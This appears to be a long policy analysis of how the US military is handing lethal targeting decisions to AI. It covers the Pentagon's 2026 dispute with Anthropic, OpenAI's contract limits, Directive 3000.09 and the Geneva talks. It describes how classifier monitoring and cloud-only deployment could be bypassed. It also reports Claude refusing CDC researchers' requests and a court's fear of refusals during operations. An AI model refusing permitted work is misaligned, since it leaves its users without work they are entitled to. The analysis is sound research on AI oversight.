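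On January 9, while the Defense Department and Anthropic were still negotiating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on February 24. According to the court's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without restrictions.

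Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks the same day. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached an agreement, but American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

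On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). One stated purpose was to "augment warfighter decision-making", the Associated Press reported in *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026). In ten months the department went from ordering prototypes to putting seven companies' products on the networks it uses to fight wars.

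### What the January memorandum did

The January 9 memorandum came from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. In it, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put the new wording into contracts. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", with the newest ones in service within 30 days of public release. One of the seven projects he launched would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

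The public text of this memorandum does not remove the human-judgment requirement, although Human Rights Watch says the memorandum "apparently removed" it. The text mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, and while a secretary can cancel a directive, he can't do so by leaving it out of a memo about something else. Hegseth did give "responsible AI" a new meaning. LexBlog reads one passage as saying that AI systems should carry no restrictions on use beyond those in statute. That passage concerns restrictions that come with a supplier's product, so it doesn't cover the directive, which is the department's own rule.

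Human Rights Watch still had grounds for concern. Hegseth ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the requirements in Directive 3000.09 are not. He wanted to remove obstacles in testing and certification, among other areas, and the directive requires both for autonomous weapons. The public text doesn't settle whether the board may waive the directive, and there is also a classified annex. If the board can waive it, it could exempt one project after another without any change to the directive's 2023 text.

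### A limit that follows the department's own rules

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The military may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract bans using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

To find out what the ban covers, a lawyer therefore has to look for other rules that require human control. The most obvious one is Directive 3000.09, which the customer, the Defense Department, issued itself. The directive requires human judgment rather than human control, so the ban might not cover any autonomous weapon that the directive allows. The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If a model picks the targets and an officer approves each one in 20 seconds, the department can argue that the model isn't directing anything independently.

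The ban can also narrow without anyone changing the contract. Suppose the department requires a person to approve each target an AI model selects, but later requires only that a commander approve the area in which the model selects targets. The table shows what three kinds of contract would let the model do, assuming the law allows both practices.

| Contract term | While a person must approve each target | After a commander need only approve the area |
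|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" and nothing more | The department's rule forbids it to select targets alone, but the contract does not | It may select targets alone |
| OpenAI's published clause | The rule and the contract both forbid it | It may select targets alone |
| Anthropic's exception | The rule and the contract both forbid it | The contract still forbids it |

In the first column, OpenAI's clause means that a unit that broke the department's rule would also break the contract, which OpenAI says it could then terminate. But the clause adds nothing in the second column, and the department could change the rule without telling OpenAI.

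OpenAI denies that its limit can move like this. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes to them would not affect the limit. When someone asked which words achieved this, Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, replied that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the published wording doesn't fix the law at that point. The wording gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but in a separate sentence about testing weapons before deployment. They read that sentence as a description of existing policy rather than a promise. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom they quote, pointed out that the department can change its own policies "whenever it wants".

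They also rely on Supreme Court cases, including *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Savings banks had signed agreements that required them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations, and Congress then changed the accounting rules that made the agreements worthwhile. The Court read the requirement as covering future laws too, which is good evidence of how American judges would read "applicable law". The other cases are less helpful, since most concern a later law that forbade something a contract had promised, such as a couple's free railway passes for life, whereas the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will become looser. A contract can hold a customer to a stricter standard than the law, as Anthropic's did. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by writing out the limit in full, without referring to anyone's policy.

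Even a clause that froze the rules of February 2026 would protect little, since the directive already allowed autonomous weapons.

The parties did write out a limit for surveillance. On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including the purchase of personal data to track them. The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before they could use OpenAI's services, so someone would have to make a new decision. The published changes did not alter the weapons clause. The Pentagon evidently could accept some restrictions in a supplier's contract, and the two sides could have required a new agreement for target selection in the same way.

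OpenAI's own summaries are stricter than the clause. In principles published in July, OpenAI said its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This sentence omits a condition in the published clause.

### A model that never leaves the server

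OpenAI places at least as much weight on how it supplies the model. It keeps the model on cloud servers, has staff with security clearances work alongside the military, and controls the "safety stack", which includes programs that monitor for forbidden uses. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs an AI model running on the weapon itself (edge deployment), which its agreement doesn't allow.

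This does rule out using OpenAI's model to complete an attack after a drone has lost its radio link, because the drone can't reach a server. Drones in Ukraine often lose the link over the last kilometer.

But a system can select a target long before that. Imagine an OpenAI model on a cloud server that reads surveillance reports, ranks 50 vehicles and sends a drone a picture and the coordinates of the top-ranked one. The drone carries a small image-recognition program made by another company. The link fails while the drone is on its way, but the drone recognizes the vehicle from the picture and attacks it. The OpenAI model selected the target, and the program on the drone only had to find it. The model stayed in the cloud throughout and needed the link only long enough to send one message.

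Real systems already divide the work in much this way. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, drones like those in Ukraine often use a cheap onboard computer for split-second recognition and leave other tasks to the cloud. The article cites a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic rejected the cloud-only argument because drones on a battlefield can belong to networks that include distant data centers. A better connection also lets drones use more powerful models, so an army has good reason to keep them connected.

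OpenAI says it can verify that the military respects its limits by running classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers by type. A classifier could probably recognize a request to rank people for attack, but it couldn't tell whether anyone studied the ranking before the strike, as a source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge. The same source said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block a use that the government considered legal, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. The published contract language doesn't mention the safety stack, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions.

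### What the contract records add

Until September 2026, most of what the public knew about these contracts came from the companies. That month, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit, though the Pentagon had blacked out much of the text. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and each contract provides for a two-way exchange of information.

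The companies also agreed to forecast the dangers of their own future products for the department, according to a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called this a conflict of interest. It also matters for how one step leads to the next, because an official deciding whether a new model is safe for a more sensitive task will rely partly on a forecast from the company that sells it. The company knows the model best, though, and the department runs its own tests before putting a model into service.

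The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003. OpenAI's deliverables included testing and refining "mission models", which the document defines as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines to do a task, as the consumer version of ChatGPT did when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize airstrikes.

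OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said after some days that it was not the final one. A separate document shows that both parties agreed to a version of P00003 on February 6. The contract that OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text beneath it. The released version also doesn't indicate which requests the models were to stop refusing. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to one. They provide no evidence that anyone meant it for choosing targets.

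A request for fewer refusals matters because a model trained to decline certain tasks could act as a crude check on uses the contract permits, much as a soldier can refuse an order. An army that asks for this may only want help with ordinary military work. A bomb-disposal team, for example, has little use for a model that won't discuss explosives. But retraining the model to stop those refusals could also remove the ones that act as a check, and a contract that only counts refusals wouldn't distinguish between the two.

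P00003 also shows how a contract can grow. It updated the July 2025 prototype agreement, and the February version extended that agreement to the whole military's classified networks. Each version needed signatures, but outsiders saw none of the paperwork until a court case forced its release.

### Who should set the limit?

The Pentagon argues that voters choose a president and Congress makes the laws, while a company that sells software has no comparable claim to decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute. He wrote that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but a supplier that the military depends on creates uncertainty if it "reserves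 control over lawful military uses of its technology".

As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act would have to phone a company in San Francisco for permission. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The district court found that Anthropic had done nothing to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it.

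Anthropic's argument was mainly about what its product could do, and it did not claim authority over military decisions. In his February 26 statement, Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes those decisions. He said current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He offered to help make the models more reliable, or to help the department move to another supplier. His objection to mass surveillance was different, because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

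The Pentagon has a good reply to this, which is that outside engineers can check a crane's limit, while Anthropic judged its own models. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so the department could argue that it should use its own tests to determine whether a model is reliable. This argument is stronger if the tests stay strict, but the January memorandum listed testing among the things that slow the department down.

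The two sides also disagreed less about weapons than their language suggested. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If so, Anthropic's exception would have restricted the department little at the time. Amodei has said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His exception was a judgment about the models of early 2026, and Anthropic could have dropped it once it thought a later model was good enough. Neither side's terms required Congress to vote on when AI could start choosing targets. Anthropic's terms would have given the company a say in that decision, while the Pentagon's would have left it to officials applying their own policy.

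OpenAI's agreement gives reason to doubt the Pentagon's stated fear about Anthropic. Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had it. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its model on cloud servers and says it keeps control of the safeguards around it, which would seem to give it more power to interfere. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, but the difference suggests that it cared most about whose terms decided what uses were allowed.

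### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on March 26, as Fortune (2026) reported, and set it aside on August 27. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit that description and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. She also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose any AI supplier.

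The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its use. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reason for refusing, in which it weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

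On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but they upheld the designation because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department can't keep using old versions forever. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, which increases this dependence on the department's suppliers.

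The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might cause deaths by refusing a task during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

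Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) similarly notes that the government had used this power mainly against hostile or compromised suppliers, and may now be able to use it against American companies whose restrictions hinder the military.

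On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins, its partial victory in California is of limited use, because the government "only had to win once", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation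 Upheld* (2026).

The cases depended on free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk". Neither court had to rule on whether an AI model should direct weapons, and a final victory for either side would not settle that question.

### Did anyone decide?

At first, the episode looks like a deliberate decision rather than drift. A defense secretary with the authority to act signed an order, the president backed him in public, and newspapers covered the quarrel for weeks. After February 2026, no senior Pentagon official could plausibly say the question of AI and autonomous weapons had never come up.

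Hegseth decided, though, that suppliers may not restrict lawful uses. His memorandum doesn't address whether a machine should choose which people to kill. The contract doesn't settle whether the Pentagon may use a commercial model that way, so a reader has to turn to the law, which sets no explicit limit, and then to the directive, which uses the flexible word "appropriate". An official can approve each of these documents without answering the question.

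The dispute therefore supports only part of the handoff thesis. Who sets the limits was an explicit policy decision, so that authority did not shift by drift alone. The record on the delegation itself fits more than one explanation. The Pentagon fought hard to keep open a use that it said it didn't want, perhaps because it meant to adopt that use later, or perhaps simply because it refused to take instructions from a supplier.

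The public also learned of the change largely because Anthropic refused it. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic had signed too, "any lawful use" would have been another standard phrase in a contract that outsiders had to sue to read. The next company with doubts about how the military uses its model now has a strong reason to settle the matter quietly, because it knows it can lose far more than one contract by refusing.

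## Has the United States already decided openly?

Since November 2012, a published US policy has allowed weapons that choose their own targets. One deputy secretary of defense signed the policy, Directive 3000.09, and another signed its revision in 2023. In 2026 the president ordered a further rewrite in a public memorandum, and the defense secretary gave a speech announcing a new command for autonomous warfare. Someone could cite this record as evidence that governments are delegating lethal decisions deliberately and openly, and that the critics of autonomous weapons have simply lost the argument.

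Some of the critics partly agree. The physicist Mark Gubrud wrote *US killer robot policy* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who oppose these weapons. He called the 2012 directive the "first openly declared national policy for killer robots" and complained that many people had mistaken it for a policy of caution.

Defenders of the rival view can also answer the complaint that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague. Rules about dangerous work often specify who may decide and what they must check first, then leave individual cases to them. A hospital, for example, doesn't list the patients its surgeons may operate on. The Pentagon could claim to have done much the same by requiring senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, and a government that sets up such a procedure has plainly thought about delegation.

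But deciding to buy autonomous systems and get them to soldiers sooner is different from deciding which lethal choices a machine may make, such as whether it may pick out a person to kill, in what kind of place, and how certain the recognition has to be. A government can make the first decision many times without making the second.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 version allowed three kinds of weapon to go through the ordinary purchasing process: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that used only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Everything else needed the two-stage senior review by three officials. The exemption for supervised weapons did not cover selecting people as targets, so a supervised gun guarding a base could skip the review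 if it shot down rockets, but not if it shot at people approaching the fence.

That condition is some of the best evidence for the rival view, because it shows that the Department of Defense had considered machines choosing human targets when it wrote the directive. The department neither banned this nor approved it in general, but left each case to three officials. It kept the condition in 2023 by limiting the exemption to "materiel" (equipment), but changed several other things.

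| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for research (before development) or acquisition (before fielding) |
| What exempt defensive weapons may protect | Crewed bases and vehicles | Those, plus deployed vehicles and vessels with nobody aboard |
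| Where those weapons may be | At the base or aboard the vehicle | Also elsewhere, linked by a network |
| Who may ask for a waiver | The three approving officials | Any one of four officials |
| Whether a waiver can cover the legal review | No | The waiver clause no longer excludes it |
| Altered versions of an approved weapon | No specific rule | New review if the changes go beyond what officials approved |

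The wider exemption is the most important loosening. The 2012 exemption presumably existed because a crew could be in danger if someone took too long to press a button. A gun on an empty drone boat protects only the boat, yet it now gets the same exemption. The gun is still allowed to attack only equipment, but the other side's boat could have people in it.

Two other changes matter less than they seem to. The 2012 text barred a drone carrying semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets by itself after losing contact with its operator, and the 2023 text has no separate rule about this. But under both versions, a drone designed to do so would need senior review unless another exemption covered it. The deputy secretary can now apparently waive the legal check in the senior review, but another clause still requires the armed services to review the legality of every such weapon they buy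 or modify.

The rule on altered versions is stricter. It is close to the limit measured from a starting point, which would have stopped the fifteen cuts to review time. Suppose officials approve a drone that hunts tanks in open desert. If engineers later teach it to recognize trucks, or a commander wants to use it in towns, the change can trigger a new review. But it must be substantial and fall outside the wording of the original approval. If officials approved attacks on "military vehicles", the trucks were already covered. Each new approval also becomes the starting point for the next comparison.

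Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, presented the 2023 revision to reporters as "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Two weeks later, experts quoted in Breaking Defense read the text as a green light. Both descriptions can be right, because the directive had never banned autonomous weapons and a clearer route to approval makes approval easier to seek.

### Has anyone used the review?

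In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out two possible explanations. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived the review for any weapon that needed it.

Little has become public since. In January 2023, campaigners asked a defense official whether any weapons had been through the review, and he said he could not comment on individual weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A spokesperson gave a reporter the same answer that September, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

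If a weapon has been through the review since 2019, senior officials have made a recorded decision about it that the public can't examine. If none has, the procedure has not yet led to a decision on whether a machine may choose human targets. The Pentagon has an ordinary reason for secrecy, since an enemy would like to know what a weapon can do by itself. But people trust a hospital's rule about who may operate because they can see that surgeons do operate and how their patients fare.

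The directive also calls for a record whenever the department decides that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Those records might reveal more than the reviews, because they would show how often officials concluded that an autonomous weapon needed no senior decision.

### Officials disagree about what the directive requires

People who administer the policy have given incompatible accounts of it. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a person has "always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous systems (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Neither version of the directive contains that requirement, or even the phrase. Two years earlier Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, raised the question of whether a human would always be in the loop for every autonomous decision and answered, "I don't think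 that's possible anymore," according to The Washington Times (2024). A colonel at the event where Martell spoke described a move from humans driving decisions to humans supervising actions.

Outsiders' accounts of the directive differ just as much. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) treated a human in the loop as a basic requirement of the first version. The review also described a period of up to ten years when the Pentagon could use fully autonomous weapons only for non-lethal force, unless senior officials waived the policy. The directive did have an expiry date ten years away, but that was an administrative deadline for renewing the document. Nothing in the text stopped the three officials from approving a lethal weapon on the first day. NOTUS reported that the directive doesn't cover the testing of AI, but the 2023 version includes requirements for it.

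Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was closer to the directive's text when he wrote to Hegseth on June 12. Gallego (2026) described procedures to ensure that autonomous weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area and allow for termination. The directive has these aims, but the commander decides how large the area is, and the wording changed from "ensure" in 2012 to "sufficient confidence" in 2023.

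This confusion casts more doubt on the rival view's claim that the decision was open than on its claim that a decision was made. Officials can settle a policy that the public misunderstands. But voters who hear from the Pentagon that a person is always in the loop haven't had a fair chance to object to a rule that doesn't require that.

### An order to rewrite it in ninety days

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It also required a classified annex by the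 same date.

One stated purpose of the update is "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". That sounds like an instruction to make the second decision, but the public text contains no guidance on which targets a machine may choose or when a person must approve an attack, and its definitions leave both questions open. AI systems must be controllable, which here means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. A person on the loop could do that without approving any particular strike. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a machine can't be part of it, but a drone that finds and attacks targets only where a commander sent it could still be said to respect it.

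Gallego worried that the "compressed" timetable left too little time to analyze the risks, and asked for answers by June 26, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). His questions included whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm, and how the new directive would guard against harm from AI targeting recommendations, which the existing directive largely leaves out.

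Horowitz was less concerned. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought it could be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months. That is a good argument for the yearly review, which would also require somebody to look at the policy even when nothing had visibly gone wrong. But officials who compare each version only with the last could still relax the policy a little every year.

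Three months after the deadline, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon released both earlier versions, so the new one may be late, but the Pentagon could also have finished it without releasing it. The president's order to rewrite the directive is a public decision, but the public doesn't yet know what was decided in response.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The clearest statement about machines starting attacks is in the April revision of the military's joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon didn't publish the revision, which Bloomberg revealed in June. A new chapter on the future envisions a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force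 to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine also warns forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but Bloomberg found that it doesn't supply any. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation can't replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for what they attack and when.

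A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and said they came from a process of several years that included exercises and wargames. Officials therefore considered the change as a whole and wrote down where it would probably lead before American forces got there.

The chapter still falls short of an explicit policy decision. "May require" is a forecast, and a chapter about future targeting doesn't authorize a unit to let AI start an attack today. Doctrine also can't give the approvals that the directive reserves for senior officials. The idea wasn't new, either. The Congressional Research Service notes that defense leaders had already said in public that the United States might have to develop such weapons if its competitors did. But the chapter can make a later step look expected. An officer who proposes a system in which AI initiates strikes will be able to cite official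 doctrine, and anyone who objects will have to argue against a direction that the military has already described as likely.

The way the document was approved fits deliberate incrementalism better than open policy. It isn't classified, but the newest version the Pentagon has released is an outdated one from 2018. When Bloomberg asked about the changes, an official replied that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. That may describe current practice accurately, but the official didn't say whether the department plans to change it. Still, staff officers often leave documents unpublished out of habit, and Bloomberg's account gives no evidence that anyone held this one back to avoid a debate.

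### From Replicator to a new command

Spending and organizational changes are the strongest evidence for the rival view, at least on whether leaders want more autonomous weapons. In August 2023, seven months after signing the revised directive, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced it in late 2025. According to CSIS, the group started with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Congress still has to fund the request, but leaders made a deliberate choice in asking for that much.

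The plans for a headquarters grew almost as quickly. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would sit inside an existing command. On September 30 he announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would have the same status as Central Command, which ran the campaign in Iran. Each armed service would also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

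A team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027, to get the command working. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule that the team's leaders set out on November 30. They were to send the forces guidance by December 4, consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31, and give the president a nominee for commander by January 7. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

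The memo also gives the command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes as bringing the forces and industry together "to rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board, so a command could carry out this mission with 100,000 drones that each have a pilot, or with drones that choose their own targets.

The Army's plans leave the same gap. On October 1 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to field "autonomous fires" and several other systems faster, by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review. Fires are weapons such as artillery and rockets. An autonomous launcher might drive itself into position and wait for a crew to send it a target, or it might find the target as well. The difference matters a great deal for the handoff thesis, but an official could fund either one as "autonomous fires."

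Congress will have several chances to ask about the command. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it alone but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. The special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has its own proposal for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with a separate budget line, dedicated careers and authority over operational testing, but less power to buy equipment. That proposal was only in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill.

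Congress could pass every part of that proposal without voting on whether a machine may choose a human target. It would have decided who buys autonomous systems, who tests them and who makes a career of operating them. Those are explicit decisions about autonomous warfare, and they would create a large group of people whose budgets and promotions depend on its growth.

### Quicker approvals and missing reviewers

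A memo on defenses against drones, which Hegseth signed on September 28, shows how the Pentagon can speed up the use of weapons without deciding what they may do. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates a new risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The department said the memo doesn't change the rules on when forces may use these systems.

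Most of this is sensible for soldiers under attack from drones. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to the secretary's office. Refusing therefore takes more work than approving, as it does for the targeting officer who can approve with one click but must write a justification to refuse. The procedure also makes someone responsible for each obstacle, so a refusal at least leaves a signed record.

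Meanwhile, fewer people have been running the safeguards. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's strategy for responsible AI, and the senior officials who review a weapon must check that it is. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were unfinished as of April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorized posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

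The investigators also surveyed officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles.

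These findings are an example of what political scientists call policy drift. The 2023 wording can stay the same while the checks behind it weaken, because a senior official who confirms that a weapon fits the strategy is relying on partly unfinished work. The vacancies may result from the reorganization rather than from any wish to weaken the reviews. The people who chose to leave them open were making a staffing decision and did not have to consider how much authority a weapon should have.

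### Two practical questions

Under the directive, a unit may send a drone to search a trench and choose which soldier to attack only if senior officials have approved that weapon for that use, or if the deputy secretary has waived their review. Someone with authority has therefore explicitly decided that such weapons need special permission. Whether anyone has given that permission is secret, and the memorandum, the doctrine and the plans for the new command don't set out the circumstances in which anyone should.

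She might then ask whether she may approve a program's list of targets after spending 20 seconds on each, and she would find much less guidance. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. The doctrine warns about relying too much on AI, but the passages Bloomberg quoted set no minimum time or evidence for a review. The law of war makes her responsible for what she attacks, but it doesn't specify how much of the choice she may leave to the software.

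The CSIS researchers want the revised directive to treat software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select targets and direct weapons against them without a person intervening. They argue that the existing definition already implies this, because it depends on what a system does and not on whether it flies. Their change would require senior review of a program that launches strikes by itself, but not of the lieutenant's program, because she presses the button.

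## What have other governments and the United Nations talks decided?

American rules don't set a minimum for what an officer must check before she approves a target that software has proposed. A draft agreement under negotiation in Geneva in September 2026 reportedly set one by requiring a person to review targets that AI had identified, until American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement.

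The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that governments have used to ban blinding lasers, among other things. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years drawing up the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding.

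### What the draft said

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the proposed definition on the last scheduled day, September 4. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not its intended purpose. It can exclude a weapon sent against a particular formation that planners have picked out, but it covers a weapon that is given only a class of targets and works out which ones to attack. Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction, so the Ukrainian Hornet would seem to be an autonomous weapon under both definitions.

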